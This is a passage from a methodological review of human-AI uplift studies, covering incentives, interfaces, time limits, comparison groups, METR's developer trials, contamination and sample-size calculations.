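There is little evidence on how long the benefits of training last. Chen and Bao's result comes from a single exam. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in a university programming course, found that brief instruction improved how students prompted a chatbot for help with learning. The researchers tested students immediately and again about six weeks later, but the later test was on paper, without AI. It can show whether students remember the advice, but not whether they still follow it when they use a chatbot.

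The advantage of training can shrink even if trained people keep their skills, as untrained people learn from everyday use or newer models respond better to vague questions. An evaluator can't assume that a training course would have the same effect now as it did in 2025.

### Practice during the study

Participants also gain practice during a study. The ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions alternated between tasks with and without models for two months, and by the end they had far more practice in questioning chatbots about biology than at the start. An average over the two months therefore describes neither first-time nor practised users. The participants may also have learned biology from the models and used it in later tasks without one, which would raise their unaided scores and make the models look less useful.

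Alternating the two conditions throughout the study at least kept practice from benefiting only one of them. It also lets researchers compare early uplift with late uplift, although ten people provide little data for this.

Over eight weeks of practice in the laboratory trial, the model group got used to chatbots and the comparison group got used to searching the web. That comparison is reasonable for studying long projects, but it is little help in estimating what a person could do in the first week. Improvement over time is also hard to attribute to practice alone, because GPT-5 became available to the model group 15 days before the end.

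### Pay, effort and the temptation to cheat

Participants paid a flat fee may give up early on hard tasks. A bonus for good results makes them try harder, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to secretly use a chatbot, which would raise that group's scores and lower the measured uplift.

Cruces and colleagues offered a bonus of 25,000 pesos (about $18) in supermarket vouchers to the best third of participants, half as much to the middle third and nothing to the rest. The top bonus was worth more than 15 hours at the minimum wage, for a task that took 21 minutes on average. The researchers ranked people only against others in the same experimental group with the same level of education, so nobody without the assistant had to compete with someone who had it. Participants working online still had a strong incentive to open another chatbot. The large difference between the groups shows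 that most of the comparison group can't have done so successfully, but some cheating could still have made the uplift look smaller than it was.

Most participants who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers argue that these participants had little or no reason to cheat. But they also had little financial reason to spend another half hour on a question that seemed hopeless without a model. If participants without a model gave up sooner, part of the uplift reflects a difference in effort.

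The laboratory trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. This may have helped to keep them, since they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but it did not directly reward success. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also recommend rewarding participants for following the rules, and letting them admit afterwards to breaking the rules without losing money. Some people won't join a study in which they might have to work without AI, whatever the pay.

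### Describing a sample

The word "novices" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know about a sample. Hong and colleagues published enough detail for a much better description of theirs:

The participants were 153 adults from the Boston area, recruited through advertisements at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. They were available to work in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and received hourly pay and a completion bonus. Their average age was between 23 and 24. Most were undergraduates, and 22 already had a bachelor's or master's degree, 15 of them in the model group and 7 in the comparison group. Half had a background in biological subjects, about a third in other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest in the humanities and other fields. Nobody had more than two weeks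 of hands-on experience in cell culture, molecular cloning or the method used to measure RNA, and the average score for biology experience was below 5 out of 30. The 127 people who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment, but the researchers relied on self-reports to measure participants' earlier experience with such models.

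The result therefore applies to able young adults with some scientific education, little laboratory practice and a short introduction to AI, not to people who have never studied science or who have spent a year learning to use a chatbot well.

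## How do the interface and the time allowed change the result?

Two groups with the same background and training can get different results from the same model if they use different software or have different amounts of time. The interface is everything between the person and the model, and each of its features affects how much of the model's ability the person can use on the task.

| Feature | What it affects |
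|---|---|
| Chat window or agent | Whether people carry out the model's suggestions themselves or the software edits files and runs code for them |
| Image upload | Whether people can show the model a problem or have to describe it |
| Search | Whether the model can look up recent or obscure facts |
| Choice of models | Whether people can compare answers or switch after a bad one |
| Built-in prompts | Whether the software asks for missing details, gives hints or organises the work |
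| Safeguards | Whether the model answers at all |

People don't always use the features they have. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, participants could use Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but used it on only 37.5% of tasks.

Safeguards can also distort the comparison between people and models. On the study's long virology task, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts. Each refusal scored zero, so the average model-alone score reflects refusals as well as knowledge of virology. A person can rephrase a refused question or try another model. Almost 90% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards in their written responses, although they may not have mentioned every refusal.

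### Same model, different interface

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment from December 2023 in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. People made closer copies with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, but the rewriting erased 58% of this gain. Rewriting was the default setting for developers, so an evaluator who left it on would have found less than half of the improvement.

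GPT-4 typically added detail, which is unhelpful when the goal is an exact copy. The added detail might help someone who wants an attractive picture from a five-word prompt.

The researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the total gain, and they attribute the other 49% to people adapting their prompts to the newer model. The split might have been different if they had started by running the DALL-E 3 prompts through DALL-E 2. Still, an evaluator who tests a new model with old prompts could miss a large part of the gain to users.

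Built-in guidance can also have a large effect. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave secondary school students GPT-4 for maths practice through one of two interfaces. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was a tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who practised without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives the exam differences as −0.19 standard deviations for the ordinary version and −0.01 for the tutor.

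The two versions differed in the information they had as well as their style of help. According to a footnote in a copy of the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the tutor's prompt also contained common mistakes and the solution to each problem. Some of the tutor's advantage during practice may come from this extra information.

Later evidence on learning is more positive. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned classes to receive AI tools designed by their own instructors either immediately or a term later. Among 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). However, the comparison classes were not given an ordinary chatbot in place of these tools, so the trial can't show how much the instructors'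 designs contributed.

In medicine, an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors the same cases but used a version of GPT-4 with a long built-in prompt. The software analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they answered before seeing it, and 75% without AI.

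Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to the new design, because unaided doctors and the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the custom version. According to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a facilitator also showed participants how to paste the whole case into the software, which may have helped by itself. The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75% at first and 82% afterward, so their improvement includes any benefit from a second look at the case.

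The order of work also affected the model's output. When the model received a doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, compared with only 3% when it received the case alone. The built-in prompt included an instruction to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but this apparently didn't work. Doctors who took the model's agreement as independent confirmation would have been misled.

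An agent changes how people and the model divide the work more than a built-in prompt does. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 programmers worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code itself. With the agent, task correctness was 35% higher and people spent about half as much of their own time. All the programmers used Copilot at least weekly and none had used a coding agent, so practised agent users might gain more. The models were similar but not identical, because OpenHands always used Claude 3.7 Sonnet while people using Copilot's chat could choose among several.

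### How uplift changes with time

Suppose that people's average score after t hours of work is

Score = M × t / (t + h)

M is the score participants would approach with unlimited time, and h is the number of hours they need to get halfway there. In this invented example, M is 60 and h is 2 for people with a model, while M is 80 and h is 32 for people without one. A working day is eight hours, and a week is five working days.

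| Time worked | With the model | Without the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 day | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 week | 57 | 44 | 13 |
| 11 days | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| 8 weeks | 60 | 73 | −13 |

A model may give people a quick start, but those who rely on it may stop improving early, while people without it learn slowly and eventually do better. A one-day trial would then show a large benefit and an eight-week trial would show harm, and both results would be correct. The opposite pattern is also possible if people need weeks of practice before a model helps them.

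The speed-up also depends on the target. Reaching 30 points takes 2 hours with the model and about 19 without it, almost a tenfold speed-up. Reaching 48 points takes 8 hours with the model and 48 without it, a sixfold speed-up. Only people without the model reach 70 points, which takes them 224 hours.

Few studies measure such curves. Zhang and colleagues collected some of the data by asking participants for their best guess every 30 minutes. On most task sets, scores with models rose over time while scores without them hardly changed, so a shorter limit would have shown less uplift. But on the long virology task, the comparison group had the higher average cumulative score throughout. Participants could stop once they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, so the later part of such a curve covers only the people still working unless researchers carry forward the answers of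 those who have finished.

The reversal in the school maths experiment has a different cause. Those students lost access to GPT-4 before the exam, whereas crossing curves require one group to keep the model throughout.

The right time limit depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A one-hour trial may be long enough to study the work of a doctor who has ten minutes per patient, but it provides little information about a project that takes months.

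### Did novices beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on the longest task. In a different part of the study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

| Task set | Novices' limit per task |
|---|---|
| Long virology task | 13 hours |
| World Class Biology (short written answers) | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding) | 5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours |
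| Virology, Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours |

The 13 hours consisted of two hours for reading a scientific paper, one hour for the first part of the task and two hours for each of the other five parts. On the three Capabilities Tests, for which Zhang and colleagues give expert scores, novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts had. Using the 13-hour figure for this comparison would wrongly suggest that novices had 26 to 52 times as long.

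"Novices beat experts" means here that novices with several models and up to 90 minutes per question outscored experts with no models and at most 30 minutes. The gap was about 6 points on the Virology Capabilities Test and 10 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

Time alone doesn't explain the scores of novices with models, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes and scored only 5% and 10% on these two tests. But experts know where to look and what to check, so they would probably use an extra hour better than novices without models did. More time could plausibly have closed a gap of 6 or even 10 points.

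It would be fairer to compare the novices' best guesses after 30 minutes with the experts' final answers, and the existing data would allow this. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, scores with models rose over time, so the novices' lead at 30 minutes was presumably smaller than 10 points.

### Reporting against two budgets

Such differences would be easier to see if evaluators reported scores against both computing and human time, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100:

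| Computing budget | 0 human minutes | 30 human minutes | 120 human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| 1 million tokens | 40 | 60 | 78 |
| 5 million tokens | 65 | 75 | 80 |

With 1 million tokens and 30 minutes, the team scores 60, which is 40 points more than the person alone in the same time and 20 more than the model alone with the same number of tokens. Another 90 minutes of human time would add 18 points, and another 4 million tokens would add 15. If an hour of work costs $40 and a million tokens cost $5, the extra time costs $60 and the extra tokens cost $20, so an employer would buy the tokens first. If the team already had 5 million tokens, the extra 90 minutes would add only 5 points.

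A token from one model may cost more and achieve more than a token from another, so money can be a better unit than tokens for comparing models. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count the minutes people spend waiting for an agent, and this decision is harder when several agents run at once.

*CentaurEval*, the coding benchmark for human-AI teams, comes close to this kind of report. Its 45 participants each did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, with up to an hour per task. The researchers also tested models without participants. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4:

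| Condition | Tasks solved | Average time | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 18.9% | 53 minutes | 0 |
| Model alone | 0.7% | 60 minutes (no human time) | 0.50 million |
| Model with procedural help | 2.9% | 58 minutes (mostly machine time) | 0.52 million |
| People with a model | 31.1% | 47 minutes | 2.20 million |

The teams used more than four times as many tokens as the model alone, but their lead also came from the human participants. When the researchers gave the model ten attempts at each task, which would take roughly 5 million tokens, it still solved only 3.1%.

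The times are harder to interpret because the researchers counted every failed attempt as 60 minutes. The averages imply that successful attempts took about 25 minutes without the model and 17 with it, but people with the model solved more tasks, so the two figures cover different sets of tasks. A true two-budget report would have to give the minutes people actually spent.

### When the person's share shrinks

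As agents do more of the work, a human uplift study can become a test of the model alone. One sign of this is that the results no longer depend on who uses the model. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied people working with coding agents and found that novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Accuracy may therefore have depended mainly on the agent, while understanding still depended on the person. Compared with people who worked without agents, agent users understood their code much less well and did little better when they had to extend it unaided.

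When novices and experts score equally, both could still be contributing something that takes no expertise, such as noticing that a program doesn't do what they asked. To find out whether they are, an evaluator has to run the model alone on the same tasks, with the same tools and computing budget.

The procedural-help condition in *CentaurEval* makes this comparison more precise. A researcher stepped in only when the software got stuck for procedural reasons and gave no hints about the solution. Restarting a stalled program takes no skill at the task, so the difference between the 2.9% solved this way and the 31.1% solved by teams is the better estimate of what people's thinking added. However, the benchmark's designers chose tasks that models could hardly ever solve alone. They also tested models from July 2025 and expected later ones to solve some of the tasks without help.

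How much of the work the person does can also vary within a single study. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants tried to hand the whole task to an agent, while others divided it into parts and worked through them with the agent. An average over both groups mixes performance close to that of the model alone with the performance of a person and model working together. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked unwritten knowledge that the participants had, so even when they delegated the whole task, the result depended on what they told it.

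If people using the model score the same as the model alone, and more time would not change their result, the test in practice measures only the model. An evaluator can then replace the participants who use the model with many runs of the model alone, but estimating uplift still requires a comparison group. A high model-alone score does not by itself justify dropping the participants, as the Oxford medical trial showed.

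The interface still affects the result when an agent replaces the human participants. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared models operating the same tools through a standard protocol called MCP with models operating them by typing text commands. On simulated household tasks, the language model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with text commands, but on simulated online shopping it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with text commands. Evaluators who use an agent therefore still have to specify the interface and the computing budget.

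## What should people with AI be compared with?

The comparison group's tools affect uplift as much as the interface and the time limit do. Suppose that people with a new model score 60 out of 100 on a task. In this invented example, an evaluator could compare them with any of five groups:

| Comparison group | Its score | Difference | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no tools | 10 | 50 | How much does the model add to what people already know? |
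| People with the internet but no AI | 30 | 30 | How much does the model add to a web search? |
| People with an open model, which anyone can download | 48 | 12 | How much does the model add to what is freely available? |
| People with the developer's previous model | 52 | 8 | How much does the new release add? |
| Experts without AI | 70 | −10 | Does the model bring people up to expert standard? |

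All five differences are correct, so a developer who wants to report a small effect and a critic who wants a large one can each find a comparison that suits them. The last one does not measure uplift, because experts are not comparable to the people with AI and nobody can randomly assign expertise. Some studies instead let the comparison group consult a human expert, which shows whether a model helps more than a teacher would.

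Studies of misuse have mostly compared people using AI with people using the internet without AI. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) quote a definition of uplift relative to "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". The status quo now includes chatbots, so the definition no longer specifies a single comparison.

An open model is the most relevant comparison when a developer is deciding whether to release a closed one. Nobody can withdraw an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a closed model that helps people only slightly more adds little new risk. But the same reasoning can justify every release in a series. If five successive models each raise people's scores by 8 points over the one before, no single comparison shows a gain of more than 8, although the total gain is 40. One practitioner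 interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. An evaluator can avoid it by also comparing every model with the same fixed baseline.

The comparison group's score can be informative too. According to METR's note on the laboratory trial, people had disagreed about what novices could do without AI, and the trial helped settle this. If a future trial finds an uplift of 15 points, readers will know that scores probably rose from about 7% to 22%, not from 30% to 45%.

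### The internet without AI

Search engines now show AI-written answers alongside their links, so people can use AI without opening a chatbot. Researchers can block these answers, as they did in the laboratory trial, but then the comparison group has a version of the internet that few people outside the study use. If they leave the answers on, they are comparing people who have a little AI help with people who have a lot. In the example above, AI answers might raise the comparison group's score from 30 to 40. Uplift would then fall from 30 points to 20 without any change in the model.

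It makes sense to block the answers when measuring how much AI adds in total, and to leave them on when deciding whether to give people another model on top of what they already have. Software has long had the same problem. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, so studies of Copilot measure what it adds to autocomplete.

*Cyborg evals* argues that an engineer who works without AI today would be significantly slower than one from before language models. A hypothetical task might have taken 8 hours without AI in 2024, but now take 20 hours without AI and 5 hours with it. AI would then make today's engineers four times as fast as they would be without it, but only 1.6 times as fast as engineers were in 2024. The first figure measures how much speed they would lose if AI disappeared, and the second measures how much faster they have become since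 2024.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes reusing old timings and expressing results in hours of unassisted engineering from 2022. Such a study would not require anyone to give up AI, but it would work only for tasks that people timed back then and that models have not seen in training. It would also replace random assignment with a comparison between different people in different years.

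### Contamination and spillover

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group use AI against the rules. It is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where participants can rarely get the drug elsewhere, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose a model adds 20 points to the score of everyone who uses it, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly does so. The group's average rises by 5 points, and the measured uplift falls to 15.

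If people cheat mainly when stuck, excluding those who cheated removes weak participants from the comparison group but not from the model group, so uplift still looks too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their original group for the main analysis, whatever they did, and estimating the effect of actually using AI as a check. In the example, 100% of the model group and 25% of the comparison group used AI, a difference of 75 points, so dividing the measured uplift of 15 by 0.75 gives the original 20. This correction works only if the researchers know how many people cheated, and if those people gained as much from AI as everyone else.

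Practitioners described several ways to prevent or detect cheating. Some provide restricted laptops or block chatbots on the network, though neither stops people from using their own phones. Others monitor the comparison group, for example with activity logs or screen recordings. Researchers can also offer an amnesty to people who admit to using AI, then check whether the results change without their data, but this misses any AI use that people don't admit.

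Spillover is harder to police because it can happen without cheating. A participant with a model might find a good method and describe it to a friend in the comparison group. Researchers can reduce spillover by scheduling the groups at different times, recruiting people who are unlikely to meet, or assigning whole classes or teams to the same condition. The last option makes the result less precise because there are fewer independent units to compare. Long, realistic studies give people more time to cheat and talk, while short, supervised ones reduce both problems but provide less information about ordinary use.

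### Does expecting help improve performance?

In a drug trial, the comparison group can take a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. No chatbot can do nothing and still be convincing, so participants know whether they have a model, and this may affect how hard they try. Researchers can keep the people who assess the work from knowing who had a model, as they did in the laboratory trial. A placeholder interface with the same layout but no AI prevents differences in layout from affecting the result, but neither measure changes what participants expect.

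Some experiments have isolated the effect of expectations by telling people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for about 50 milliseconds. The 64 people in the analysis did half of the 400 trials believing that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress level, which electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured, and the other half believing that the AI was off. The researchers had told some people that the system improved performance and the rest that it worsened it. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both did somewhat better when they thought it was on. A statistical model of their decisions suggested that they took in information faster in those trials.

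Other experiments found no such benefit. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of the three rounds, the researchers told them that AI was assisting the mouse. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed and accuracy did not differ significantly. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), descriptions of a sham AI raised people's expectations but did not change how many errors they made in word puzzles.

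Expectations are therefore unlikely to explain very large differences, such as novices' accuracy on biology questions rising from 5% to 17%, but they could explain part of a small one. The letter task took about 17 minutes, so participants had little reason to give up. In a study that lasts for weeks, people who feel unlucky to be in the comparison group might well give up, and these experiments cannot show how large that effect would be.

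The closest thing to a placebo may be an older model with the same interface, if participants don't know which model they have. Both groups then expect help, but the study measures only what the newer model adds to the older one. Whether to remove the effect of expectations depends on the study's question. An employer who buys a chatbot for the staff also gets any extra effort from enthusiasm, whereas someone comparing two models' capabilities wants to exclude it.

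### METR's two developer trials

METR's trials with software developers show that a comparison with work done without AI can fail even when the random assignment works. Developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomised which ones they would do with AI. It then compared this work with the same developers' work on their other tasks without AI.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. A follow-up that began in August 2025 included 10 of them and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

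| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The point estimates went from AI slowing developers down to AI making the returning ones about 1.2 times as fast (1 / 0.82), but both later intervals include zero. The ten who returned may also differ from the six who did not.

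METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI would save 18 hours on one such task, as much as it would save on 180 hours of work if it cut the time by 10%.

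METR also reduced pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept tedious work. METR believes, based on interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the change, but the trial cannot separate the two causes.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the hardest ones, the measured average time without AI is too short, and AI looks less useful than it is. Developers who used agents also found it hard to record their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. An hour of waiting may take up a full hour of a developer's time or almost none, depending on what else they get done. Finally, some said that the quality of the finished code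 differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time did not always involve the same work.

### How missing tasks hide the benefit

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take one hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them, which the developers submit to the study, and by 60% on the other 30, which they withhold.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
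|---|---|---|---|
| 70 submitted | 70 | 63 | 10% |
| 30 withheld | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| All 100 | 100 | 75 | 25% |

The study finds a saving of 10%, but the true figure is 25%. Random assignment cannot correct this, just as it cannot correct for missing developers, and a larger sample would only estimate the 10% more precisely. The bias can also grow as AI improves. If a better model saved 90% on the withheld tasks, the true saving would rise to 34%, but the study would still find 10%.

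In METR's data, the tasks that developers expected to gain most from AI seem to have gained more. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these had gained about as much as the highest estimates in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large effect, and no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted, but the result shows that selection on this scale could hide most of the benefit.

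### Which tasks should count?

The 25% in the example is based on the assumption that the developers would have done all 100 tasks without AI. In practice, people take on some tasks only because AI has made them easy. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks (tasks people would do without AI), uplift on new tasks (tasks they choose when they have AI) and uplift in the value of their work.

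In one of its examples, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer produces four documents and eight changes a day instead of four of each. The old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

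The three measures differ more when AI has a larger effect. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

This ordering assumes, among other simplifications, that people know how much AI helps with each task. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. Still, the distinction limits what we can conclude from the missing tasks. A job that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI may be one that nobody would have attempted without AI. Leaving it out understates how much faster AI makes developers at the work they now do, but counting it as 18 hours saved may overstate the value of having AI.

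### Other ways to measure the effect

METR has proposed six alternatives to its original design:

| Proposal | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept a brief period without AI | Costs more per hour and provides no evidence about months of ordinary work |
| Data on everyday AI use | Covers people and tasks that the trials miss | Has no comparison group |
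| Questionnaires | Cheap, and open to people who refuse to work without AI | Relies on people's guesses about working without AI |
| Fixed tasks | Developers cannot withhold the tasks that suit AI best | Tasks may not resemble developers' own work |
| Tests of agents working alone | Easy to repeat | Does not measure uplift |
| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Reduces the selection of tasks | More people may refuse, and differences in skill make the result less precise |

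Higher pay might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they could still withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Fixed tasks would prevent that, although people could still decline to take part.

METR has tried some of the cheaper options. METR (2026) studied 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code and estimated that seven of its technical staff did the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without the agent. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. In a similar analysis of coding-agent use, Epoch AI explains that such estimates run high because engineers would not have built the same things without AI.

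METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

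METR lists no third trial of developers working with and without AI in either *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research list, which runs to August 2026, or its *Notes*, which run to mid-November. A note from July 2026 instead infers uplift from output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and the note argues that coding agents alone therefore more than double what individual researchers there achieve. This conclusion depends on economic assumptions about what the extra code is worth. With the value formula from the engineer's example, eight times as many code changes and the same number of documents would multiply value by about 2.8 (the square root of 8).

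METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 gave everyone a model and a fixed task, so developers who won't work without AI could take part, and nobody could withhold the tasks that suit AI best. To estimate the total uplift, METR would still need people who work without AI, or reliable old timings.

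## How much do people differ, and how many does a study need?

After choosing a comparison group, an evaluator has to decide how many people to recruit and how many tasks to give them. The answer depends on why scores differ. One can think of a score as a sum of parts, as in this invented example of a person who works with AI on a test marked out of 100:

| Part | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
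| Average | 40 | What people score without AI, across all people and tasks |
| Task | −10 | This task is harder than most |
| Person | +12 | This person does better than most, with or without AI |
| Average uplift | +10 | What AI adds for people in general |
| Person's own response to AI | +5 | This person gains more from AI than most |
| Residual noise | −7 | Everything else |
| Score | 50 | |

Residual noise includes luck, tiredness, a strict grader, and how well the task suits the person. An evaluator can't tell from a single score how much each contributed. But if several people do several tasks, the evaluator can see which differences recur. One above-average score may be luck, but someone who beats the average on most tasks is probably a strong performer.

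### Estimating the parts

The standard method for estimating these parts is generalisability theory, which Shavelson and Webb trace to a 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser in their review *Generalizability Theory* (1981). Older test theory treated a score as a true score plus a single error, whereas generalisability theory divides the error by source and estimates a variance for each. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because the variances of unrelated parts add up to the total variance.

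Brennan (1992), in an introduction also called *Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of a writing test in which raters mark essays on set topics. These are his invented variances for one essay marked by one rater:

| Source of differences in scores | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some people write better than others | 0.25 |
| Some topics are harder | 0.06 |
| Some raters are stricter | 0.02 |
| People do better on some topics than on others | 0.15 |
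| Raters disagree about who writes well | 0.04 |
| Raters are stricter on some topics | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The examiner can use these estimates to predict how precise a different test would be, by dividing each variance by the number of topics, raters or topic-rater pairs it involves. If everyone writes on the same three topics for the same two raters, hard topics and strict raters affect everyone equally, so they don't change how people compare. The error variance in that comparison is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. Real differences in writing ability then account for 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 74%, of the variance in people's average marks. Doubling the topics would raise this to 82%, but doubling the raters would raise it only to 78%, although both changes require 12 marks per person.

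AI adds another source of error, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that each participant sees only one of the possible answers, so this variation is mixed with the residual noise. They suggest measuring it separately by giving the model the same input many times, but this can't show how a different answer would have changed the rest of a participant's conversation.

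Peh and colleagues also stress that people's results on one task only weakly predict their results on another, so a test that ranks individuals needs many tasks. An evaluator who wants only the average uplift usually needs more people instead.

### More people or more tasks?

Suppose that P people work with AI, another P people work without it, and everyone does the same T tasks. The standard error of the uplift, which is roughly how far chance typically moves the result from the true value, is

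Standard error = √(2 × (s_p²/P + s_r²/(P × T)))

Here s_p is the standard deviation of people's stable levels, and s_r is the standard deviation of the residual noise in a single score. If s_p is 15 points and s_r is 25, then with ten people per group and 20 tasks per person, the formula gives √(2 × (225/10 + 625/200)) = 7.2 points.

| People per group | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 7.2 points |
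| 10 | 40 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5.1 points |

Giving these ten people more tasks measures their ability more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the stronger people happened to end up in one group. Only adding more people reduces the risk of that imbalance.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a study with ten people per group could find an uplift of 10 points and still be unable to rule out zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points, a study would need about 40 people per group. For an uplift of 5 points it would need about 160, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

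Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls the winner's curse. With ten people per group, a result has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true uplift is 5 points, every significant positive result will be at least about 2.8 times the true uplift.

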